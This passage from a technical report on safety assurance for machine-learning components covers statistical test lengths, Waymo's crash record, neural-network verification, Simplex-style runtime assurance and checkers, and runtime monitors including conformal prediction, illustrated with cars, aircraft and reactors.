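Suppose a detector misses each sign with probability p, and the misses are independent. The chance that it gets through n signs without a single miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the true probability is below p, the test must be long enough that a detector as bad as p would pass it no more than 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

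The approximation works for small p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a budget of one miss in 500, the team needs to test the detector on about 1,500 different signs without a miss. A detector with a true miss rate of one in 500 would pass this test about one time in twenty.

The same rule applies to rates per hour or per kilometre. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) uses the ISO 21448 form of the rule, in which the distance to drive is −ln(α) divided by the permitted rate, with α = 0.05 for 95 percent confidence.

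| Target | Test needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| One missed sign in 500 | 1,500 signs, or 3,000 miles at 500 signs per 1,000 miles |
| One undesired event per million km | 3 million km |
| 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour (upper limit of SIL 2) | 340 years on one device |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour (upper limit of SIL 3) | 3,400 years on one device |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 340,000 years on one device |

A thousand identical devices could complete the SIL 3 test in 3.4 years, but only if nobody changed the software during the test. The test must also resemble real use. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* stresses that the method must cover the relevant hazardous scenarios, for example through the choice of routes. Driving three thousand miles in sunny Arizona would reveal little about how a vehicle performs in fog.

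If the team planned for no failures and one occurs during the test, it can't keep driving until the average looks acceptable, because that gives a bad system extra chances to pass. The paper requires the team to modify the system, depending on how severe the event could have been, and begin a new test. The team can decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, but it then needs about 4.7/p trials, or about 6.3/p to tolerate two.

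By the same rule, demonstrating even a 95 percent detection rate in one combination of conditions takes 59 signs without a miss, so testing all 1,728 combinations separately would take about 102,000 signs. Demonstrating a miss rate of one in 500 in each combination would take 2.6 million. In practice a team has to group the conditions and assume that they do not interact much, although Hawkins expects trouble in combinations such as fog and low light.

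In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish failure rates below roughly 10⁻⁷ per hour. They also considered whether engineers could avoid this limit by having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote. Engineers could multiply the versions' small failure probabilities together only if the versions failed independently, and demonstrating that independence would itself take an infeasible amount of testing. Their argument concerned ordinary software, but it applies with more force to a large neural network because its engineers have less other evidence to rely on.

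The stop-sign budget can still be tested, since 1,500 signs is an ordinary test programme, but test results alone cannot support a SIL 3 claim for a network. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) concludes that before mass deployment, a maker of driverless cars needs a source of confidence that does not depend on a record of safe driving over a very long distance.

### Two hundred and seventy million miles

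The best-known use of the 3/p rule is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires about 96 deaths.

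Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven almost the first of those distances, with 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. This does not complete the 2016 test, which allowed no deaths. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the death still counts in this comparison because the human figure of 1.09 also includes deaths regardless of fault. The article covers only crashes between June 2025 and May 2026, so the number of deaths over all 271 million miles may be higher. Even if this were the only one, the data would show with 95 percent confidence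 only that the rate is below 1.75 per 100 million miles. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, it gives a reduction of 95 percent, or 55 crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Any weakness in the record is more likely to be in the estimate of what human drivers would have done.

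That estimate requires judgement. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while human drivers often don't, so the company applies a 32 percent correction to the human injury figures for crashes that never reached the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be above 70 percent. IIHS made its own comparison using about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the 736 crash reports for automated vehicles and kept only the 22 percent that a reasonable person would have reported to the police (ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*). On this basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

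The roads also differed somewhat. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The average human driver also includes people who are drunk or exhausted, so the result does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Whoever sets the failure budget must decide whether to require that. For a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, the drivers they replace seem the fairer comparison.

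The record is good evidence that Waymo's whole system, with its sensors, maps and fallbacks, has caused less harm than human driving on the surface streets where it operated. It can't be applied to another company's cars, and it doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo paused its service in May 2026 to improve how the cars handle construction sites. The miles span years of software releases, so no single version drove them all. The record also doesn't give a failure rate for any one component, because a component can fail without causing a crash, as when a car misses a stop sign at an empty crossing.

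The 271 million miles aren't enough to demonstrate SIL 3 either. At an average of 15 miles an hour, they take about 18 million hours, and the 3/p rule requires 30 million hours without a dangerous failure.

### Proving properties of a network

Mathematical proof can cover more inputs than any test. A program called a verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property of the output, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. For an image classifier, the set is usually every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the property is that the network still gives the correct label. The verifier proves this, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

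The leading verifiers calculate upper and lower bounds for each neuron and carry them through the network layer by layer. For example, a toy network might take an input x between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, another does the same for −x, and the network adds the two outputs. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so adding their upper bounds gives a limit of 2. The true maximum is 1, because for any x at least one neuron outputs 0. To prove that the sum stays below 1.5, a verifier splits the problem at x = 0. In each half, one neuron always outputs 0, so the upper bound falls to 1, which completes the proof. Real networks can need so many splits that verifiers run out of time.

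Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The winner's results on five sets of problems show how much a verifier's success depends on the network.

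| Network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions (13,000 parameters, 5 inputs) | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG-16 image classifier (138 million parameters) | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector (images of 52 × 52 pixels) | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers (68,000–76,000 parameters) | 200 | 123 | 0 |
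| Traffic-sign classifiers (0.9–1.8 million parameters) | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The National Academies wrote in 2025 that such methods do not scale to large, deep networks. The VGG-16 result shows that this claim is too sweeping, although some of its 18 problems alter only a single pixel. Size is clearly not the only obstacle, since the traffic-sign networks have about a hundredth as many parameters. Two of them classify more than 95 percent of ordinary German test images correctly, yet in at least 36 of the 45 problems a small change to the pixels produces a wrong answer. A network can therefore score well on a test and still fail on many slightly altered images. These networks restrict most of their parameters to +1 or −1 to save computing power, so the result does not apply to every sign detector.

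Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Ladner and colleagues include classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. When each pixel may change by up to 2/255 of its range, the best classifier labels 84 percent of unaltered images correctly, and for 66 percent of images the label is both correct and proved not to change. For a wider version, the figures are 85 and 60 percent. At 8/255, the networks label only about 57 percent of unaltered images correctly and have proofs for about 35 percent. A car maker is unlikely to accept a detector that misses more signs in exchange for a guarantee about slightly altered pictures of the ones it finds.

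Even a complete set of such proofs would leave most of the stop-sign problem unsolved. Each proof covers only small pixel changes to one labelled picture, so none covers a sign that no one has photographed. Fog, dirt or a different viewing angle changes many pixels by far more than the proofs allow. One set of problems in the competition uses realistic camera movements, but these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 15 metres per second covers in less than a millionth of a second.

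The property being proved can also be weaker than the requirement. For the YOLO detector, the verifiers had to prove that at least one box still identifies the same object. That is relevant to missed signs, but it does not limit false detections or require the box to be within 1.2 metres of the sign. Even with bigger or faster verifiers, an engineer could not prove that the detector finds every stop sign without a definition of a stop sign in terms of pixels, which nobody has.

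Verifiers are software and can have bugs. In the competition, 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one from the winner were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with the winner's 123. That could be progress or a bug, and these problems are poorly suited to showing which, because their designers had removed the cases where an attack easily found a counterexample. Rounding is another difficulty, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but the chip in the car rounds its results. The organisers want future verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check. Until they do, a safety team should require evidence that the verifier itself is reliable.

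Verification is most useful when the inputs are a few physical quantities and an engineer can write down the requirement. Three tools settled all 186 of the ACAS Xu problems, some of which originally took days or never finished. The reactor's learned controller would also be a good candidate for verification. It could read a few temperatures and pressures, and its team could use a verifier to try to prove that it never calls for more heat when the pressure is above a stated limit.

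## Containing a defect with checkers, limits and fallbacks

Neither testing nor proof can yet show that a large network is free of dangerous errors, so engineers design the rest of the system to limit the harm an error can do. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a British safety consultancy's report for the UK's nuclear regulator, describes three claims that could justify using an AI component: that its failure is tolerable because nothing it does can lead to a hazard, that other parts of the system stop its failures from causing harm, or that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A designer can make different claims for different hazards in the same system.

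### What each claim obliges the designer to prove

To claim that failure is tolerable, the designer has to know every output the component can produce and show that the system stays safe with any of them. If the reactor's learned controller set both the heating and the flow of coolant, the reactor would have to tolerate full heating with no coolant. People can also turn a harmless output into a harmful action. In Adelard's example, an AI analyses logs and cannot shut down the plant, but operators act on its conclusions, so the designer has to consider what they would do if the conclusions were wrong. Safe outputs alone don't justify using the AI, because a random number generator with the same output limits would be just as safe. The designer must also show that the AI does the job better than a conventional component.

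A designer who claims that other parts of the system prevent harm has to show that those parts detect the problem in time, respond safely, and can't be disabled by a failure of the AI. Adelard points out that if conventional software could determine the correct output for every input, nobody would need the AI. The protection therefore usually checks something simpler than correctness. For example, a checker in a car may be able to determine whether the car can still stop before the nearest solid object, even though it can't determine whether the detector has labelled every object correctly.

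A designer who claims that an AI system's benefits outweigh the risk has to compare the system with the alternatives, including conventional software and human operators, and count any danger involved in recovering from the AI's failures. UK nuclear regulation also expects the remaining risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Adelard considers this hard to show for an AI that is slightly better on some inputs but can fail in significant new ways. Waymo's injury record is the kind of evidence needed to show that the benefits outweigh the risk, but it took years of driving to collect, so a company launching its first product has nothing comparable.

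### Removing authority and separating the parts

The strongest containment measure is to give the learned component no authority over the safety function, as with the reactor's conventional trip. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with security agencies from six other countries, covers the computers that run power stations, water treatment and other physical processes. It states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because they can invent plausible but false information. It also recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. A model that predicts when a generator needs maintenance can work this way, since it only has to read data.

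That advice dates from December 2025, and language models have improved since, but it remains sound because it doesn't depend only on how often they invent things. Even for a model that rarely made mistakes, engineers would need evidence that dangerous failures stay within a limit such as SIL 2's, and existing methods can't supply it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position on cars, drones and robots. It proposes letting large general-purpose models interpret a scene or propose a plan, but not control the machine directly. Other software would check their output wherever engineers can specify what a correct output is. The paper is a research agenda, so it supports the principle with argument, not test results.

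Separate functions often share a computer, where a fault in one can cause another to fail. In ISO 26262, freedom from interference means the absence of such cascading failures, which engineers look for in memory, timing and communication. A learned component could overwrite the checker's data, take so much processor time that the checker runs late, or flood the channel that carries the brake command.

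*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a partition that addresses all of these. A hypervisor, a small program that divides one chip between several operating systems, kept a neural network apart from the safety software. Each side had its own memory and processor cores, and the hypervisor limited how much one side could slow the other by competing for shared memory. In the test rover, the two sides exchanged data through one-way buffers, and only the safety software could reach the motors.

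The smallest margin was in timing. Their other test system balanced a pendulum upright and needed a new command every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, sending data to the network and getting a command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest response met the deadline by less than 0.03 milliseconds, and a longer test might have found a slower one. The safety software therefore checked for a fresh command and could switch to its own controller if none had arrived.

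### Limiting what the component can command

A partition does not stop a wrong command that arrives intact and on time. Designers can cap such a command in software or fit a mechanical stop that keeps a valve from opening too far. A fixed cap is easy to verify, but it has to be safe in the worst situation, which often makes it too strict for ordinary ones.

Nesti and colleagues divided the space around obstacles into zones and set the rover's speed limit by zone, using distances measured by lidar, a sensor that uses laser pulses. The safety software limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the next. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. In one test, the team simulated an attack that raised the network's top speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover weaved more than usual, but the safety software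 limited its speed near the walls and it reached the end of the 20-metre corridor. In another test, the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the software ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

The team made the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only two metres wide. They justified this partly by the network's normal speed limit of 1 metre per second, which the simulated attack removed. The successful run is therefore weaker evidence for the side zones than for the front zones, which the team tested at the rover's full speed of about 3 metres per second.

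Cars need a similar rule for traffic. Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed one in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It includes a formula for the gap a car must keep from the one ahead:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the speed of the following car and u is the speed of the car in front. The following car takes a time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than B. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 22 metres.

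Engineers can verify software that applies this formula, but the formula's guarantee depends on the values they choose. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry, it stops much faster than it could by braking, and 22 metres may not be enough. Allowing for every such crash would require a much longer gap, which other drivers would keep filling.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

Runtime assurance uses a simple, verifiable component to monitor a complex one and intervene before the system becomes unsafe. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the idea with the Simplex architecture. In Simplex, an unverified controller runs the system while the system is in a safe set, which contains the states from which a verified backup can still prevent harm. A decision module checks the state at short intervals, switches to the backup before the system leaves the safe set, and switches back once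 the system is well inside it again.

Consider a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. A learned planner is the unverified controller, and the backup is a program that brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the decision, the distance the car needs is:

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 ≈ 43 metres

The checker must therefore act while the obstacle is at least 43 metres away. If it checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the switching rule should use about 45 metres. A planner that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, would start about 77 metres away, and the checker would never need to intervene. But the safe set depends on how much grip it assumes. On a road so slippery that the tyres can't deliver more than 3 metres per second squared, the checker would have to act at 77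 metres.

The range of the checker's sensor also limits the car's speed. If the sensor is guaranteed to detect obstacles only within 60 metres, the car must not exceed 24 metres per second, the speed at which it needs 60 metres to stop.

For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues had to calculate the safe set from two angles and their rates of change. They combined these into an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and still, and scaled it so that the backup could recover from any state with an index below 1. The decision module switched to the backup when the index reached 1, and back to the network only after it fell below 0.1. Without the gap between these thresholds, control could switch back and forth many times a second.

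Strictly, the decision module should use the state it predicts for the next step, because a single bad command could move the pendulum from inside the safe set to a state from which it can't recover. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction to save computing time. They argued that their safe set was much smaller than the true one, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Leaving it out is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but a safety case for a car would need a calculated margin.

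ASTM F3269, a 2017 standard practice for drones, applies the same approach to aircraft with "complex functions", which include learned components. According to *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), the aim is for the US aviation regulator to accept the monitors and architecture as sufficient, so that a manufacturer can change the complex function without recertifying the aircraft. This would be very useful for learned components, because every retraining changes their behaviour. As with the reactor's trip, the manufacturer would still have to track how often the backup acts.

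Simplex can be abrupt because it replaces the main controller entirely. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a gentler method, which its developers tested on an F-16 fighter with a human pilot. Their software left safe commands alone and changed unsafe ones as little as possible to keep the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and position. The paper reports that it succeeded throughout the flight tests. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives three reasons engineers may still prefer Simplex on small computers: filters that adjust commands can chatter, designs that blend two controllers are hard to certify, and calculating every state the system could reach takes a lot of computation.

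### Experiments with taxiing aircraft and hidden pedestrians

Boeing developed an experimental neural network that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for its failures in a flight simulator and found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the line or left the runway. Retraining eliminated several of these failures, but the network may still have others that the search missed.

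Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace added monitors to a neural network used for aircraft taxiing, in an architecture that follows ASTM F3269. One monitor estimated the distance from the centreline with GPS, another found the painted line with conventional image processing, and a third used inertial sensors. A selector used the estimate with the highest confidence. The system could let the aircraft continue at normal speed, slow it down or stop it. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, which reduced needless stops on the runway.

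To provoke failures, the team used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and steered the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and steered it at noon. In the runs Cofer presents, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These runs show that the mechanism can work, but he gives no totals, so they don't show how often it would fail.

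*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), which converts a safety requirement into a precise formula about signals and time, and then into a small program that checks the formula while the system runs. Yang and Wang tested FAME on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required any object the detector classifies as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames.

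The test had 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed the requirement in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of the failures it caught, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row, and the monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking had vanished. The monitor gave no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios.

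Detecting 29 of 31 failures is a rate of 94 percent, but with so few failures the true rate could be as low as 79 percent. Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6 percent, or about one in 28 ordinary scenarios. That would be far too many for a car that brakes hard at each alarm. The results also cover only the alarms, not what the car would do next. At 20 metres per second the alarm would come too late, because the rule applies only within 30 metres and the car needs 43 metres to stop.

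In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rule did not cover. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the detector must never classify a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator has a record of which objects are pedestrians, but a car on the road does not. The car would need a second source of information to apply this rule, or to catch a pedestrian that the detector misses entirely.

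### When the checker brakes for everything, or misses the same things

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a checker that has its own way of finding obstacles. It uses a conventional program to group lidar points into solid objects. The program can't distinguish a person from a post, but engineers can calculate the distance at which it is guaranteed to detect an object of a given height. To simulate a learned driver that had missed a stationary obstacle, the team replayed the commands it had given on an empty road. They ran each combination ten times.

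| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle close by in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | Hit it in all 10 runs | Completed 10 of 10 runs |
| With the lidar checker | No collisions | Completed 1 of 10 runs |
| With a lidar checker that also uses lane markings | No collisions | Completed 7 of 10 runs |

The basic checker prevented every collision, but in nine runs out of ten it also made the car stop for an obstacle that was not in its way. The improved checker used the learned system's estimate of the lane markings and merely released the throttle for objects in the next lane.

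Safety engineers normally forbid a checker to use data from learned components, because an error in the data could disable the protection. Bansal and colleagues prove that a checker can use the lane estimate and keep its guarantee against missed obstacles, provided that lane detection works and neither depends on obstacle detection nor feeds into it. The guarantee fails if the checker uses data from a learned component upstream of the detector. Suppose a learned program cleans up the camera images for both the detector and the checker. If the program fails and the detector misses an obstacle, the system fails when the detector's error affects the driving (probability f₁) and the program's fault also passes through the checker (probability f₃). The chance of a system failure is then f₁f₃ instead of zero. With f₁ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.2, it is 10 percent.

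The independence condition needs more scrutiny than the paper gives it. In the experiment, the lane estimate came from the same end-to-end model that drove the car, so an unusual scene could affect both outputs. The paper's guarantee does not cover such double failures or establish how likely they are. It also assumes that obstacles are stationary. Bansal and colleagues note that it still holds for objects moving away, as on a motorway, but this checker does not yet solve the problem of crossing pedestrians.

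### Unsafe fallbacks and disabled protection

Stopping is the usual fallback, but it can be dangerous. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. An aircraft taking off can brake safely only up to a certain speed. Above that speed, too little runway remains and continuing is normally safer, so a "halt" command that protects a taxiing aircraft could cause a crash. Designers therefore have to test the fallback, as well as the learned component, across the system's operating conditions.

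Yang and Wang describe two alternatives to stopping. The system can switch to a backup that provides a minimal service, or it can continue more cautiously, for example at a lower speed and with a longer following distance. But in many cases Adelard expects the system to hand control to a person, because conventional software can't do what the AI does. CISA warns that when AI directly controls a process, a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills to run the plant without it. It recommends setting performance and safety thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and updating existing safety plans with procedures for bypassing the AI. Operators need to practise those procedures so that every shift includes someone who has run the plant by hand.

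Protection can also be present but switched off. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, but this was inactive whenever Uber's own system was driving, according to the 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also programmed it to delay emergency manoeuvres by one second because it was concerned about false alarms. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene, but that person was looking at a phone.

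The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so it first detected Herzberg roughly 110 metres away, more than twice its stopping distance, but she had not yet reached its lane. A checker that reacted only to objects in the lane would have had much less time, and one that reacted to everything nearby would have stopped the car for many harmless objects on other trips. Uber's one-second delay responded to this difficulty, but it removed protection when the danger was real. A safety case that relies on emergency braking needs evidence that the braking stays active in every driving mode and that false alarms are rare enough that nobody will want to suppress the braking.

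### Where no simple safe state exists

Some engineers doubt that containment can work for the most capable systems. Cofer asks whether it is possible to build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. Adelard adds that nobody can list all the sequences of actions open to a fully autonomous system, so a monitor may be able to react only after the system has entered an unsafe state. Tight limits would make the system easier to monitor, but they could remove the reason for using AI.

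Even partial containment lets the safety case rest on weaker claims about the network. Conventional software can sometimes check an AI's result before anyone uses it, even if it couldn't have produced the result itself. Adelard's examples include modelling an AI-generated design and testing a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a simulation of the real plant. If the check is reliable, the AI can fail often without causing harm.

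A checker can also trigger replanning before it forces a stop. In a second simulator, Bansal and colleagues sent the location of the missed obstacle to the planner, which could then choose another route around it. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. In the first simulator, every run with an obstacle in the car's lane had ended in an emergency stop. The comparison is loose because the simulators used different planners, but it suggests that a system with an early warning can often avoid an emergency stop.

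Designers can sometimes create a safe state by restricting where and how fast the system operates. A driverless shuttle could use only roads with room to pull over, and drive slowly enough to stop within its sensor's guaranteed range. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, so its backup must be able to fly and land it. If engineers can't build such a backup, they have to support the safety claim with evidence about the learned component itself. That evidence is not available for a large neural network performing a function that needs SIL 3, so a person or conventional software should keep control of that function.

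## Detecting when the model cannot be trusted

A checker examines what a learned component does, while a runtime monitor estimates whether the system should trust the component on the current input. If it shouldn't, the system can slow down, use another sensor or switch to its backup before a mistake causes harm. The monitor has no correct answer to compare with the component's, so it has to rely on indirect signs that the component may be wrong.

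### What goes in and what comes out

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operating conditions. The detector may also not have learned a rare European sign, which is within those conditions, because few training images show it. It can also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers set up the training, and no single monitor covers all three cases.

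| Monitor | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-conditions check | Position, speed, weather and similar readings, often from separate sensors | Whether they are within the stated limits |
| Out-of-distribution detector | The image or other input | How much it differs from the training data |
| Uncertainty estimate | The component's scores, or the answers of several versions of it | How doubtful the answer is |
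| Internal-state monitor | Values from neurons inside the network | Whether they resemble those that accompany correct answers |
| Consistency check | Successive answers, or answers from different sensors | Whether they fit together |
| Conformal prediction | An answer, plus the errors on a calibration set | A set of answers or an enlarged box, with a stated chance of containing the truth |

An operating-conditions check is easy to verify when it compares measured quantities with fixed limits. Other conditions are hard to measure. Adelard's example is a detector designed for certain lighting, where software would have to judge from an image whether the light is good enough. The designers may have to choose narrower conditions that they can check, or install lamps.

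A simple out-of-distribution detector measures the brightness of each image and raises an alarm if it falls outside the range that covers nearly all the training images. A more elaborate detector uses a network trained to compress and rebuild the training images, and treats an image as unfamiliar if the network rebuilds it badly. Hodge and colleagues warn that a new kind of object may be hard to detect because it shares its texture or shape with a familiar one.

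Engineers can estimate uncertainty by measuring how much answers differ between separately trained networks, or between repeated runs of one network with random neurons switched off. Both methods take extra computing time, and networks trained on the same pictures can give the same wrong answer. Internal-state monitors address a different problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes how an image can look normal and produce a confident answer even when the features the network relies on are missing from its internal values.

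Consistency can be checked over time, as in Yang and Wang's alarm for a tracked pedestrian who suddenly vanishes, or between sensors, by comparing the camera's results with the lidar's.

Missed objects are especially hard for a monitor to catch because the detector produces no output to examine. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a lidar detector's internal state, tested on 6,019 frames of recorded driving. In 918 frames, the detector missed or badly misplaced at least one road user in the 50 metres ahead. When the monitor was sensitive enough to flag 95 percent of those frames, it also flagged 76 percent of the good ones, producing about 870 correct alarms and 3,900 false ones. At a setting that caught only half of the bad frames, it flagged 24 percent of the good ones. Looking at several frames together helped a little. In one version of the monitor,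 using eight frames instead of one reduced the false alarms at the 95 percent setting from 83 to 77 percent of good frames.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's rough score into a set of answers with a stated chance of containing the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, which works with any trained model. For a classifier of roadside objects, the steps are:

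1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10 percent.
2. Collect n labelled images that the classifier has never seen, for example 500.
3. Score each image as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 500 images and an α of 0.1, this is the 451st.
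5. For each new image, report every class whose probability is at least 1 minus that score.

If the 451st score is 0.7, the classifier reports every class with a probability of at least 0.3. An image that gets 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "statue" produces a set with both, which tells the car that it can't rule out a pedestrian. The guarantee is:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct class) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

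With 500 images, the probability is between 90 and 90.2 percent. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 451 is 451/501, or 90.02 percent. This holds even for a poor classifier, but its sets are too large or too arbitrary to be useful.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that changing the order of the calibration examples and the new one leaves their joint distribution unchanged (*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, 2025). In practice, future data have to resemble the calibration data. The assumption fails if a team calibrates on summer pictures and the car then drives through snow. Video frames also need care, because 500 frames from one journey contain much less information than 500 frames from different journeys.

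Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee holds only on average. If 5 percent of images show fog, the set could contain the correct class 92 percent of the time in clear weather and only 50 percent in fog, and the average would still be about 90 percent. A team with enough foggy images can calibrate for fog separately. Very low error rates also need a lot of data. In step 4, the position is beyond the end of the list unless n is at least 1/α − 1, so an error rate of one in a thousand needs at least 999 images, and one in ten million needs about ten million.

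*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to detectors that find the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The landing system calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's corners, so the detector's box has to contain the whole runway. The two detectors scored 97 and 98 percent on the usual accuracy measure, but very few of their boxes contained the whole runway. Zouzou and colleagues measured how far each side of the box fell short on calibration images, then moved the sides outwards by an average of 7 to 12 pixels. The enlarged boxes contained the runway in 74 to 77 percent of cases, above the target of 70 percent. A landing system would need a much stricter target and therefore larger boxes. The method also can't help when the detector misses the runway, because there is no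 box to enlarge.

### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of monitor on the same task in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained a small runway detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place, meaning that the fit between its box and the true box was below 0.7.

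The operating-conditions monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees. The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied its pixels are) and number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The out-of-model-scope monitor rejected detections whose values in the network's last layer fell outside the ranges the monitor had learned from correct detections.

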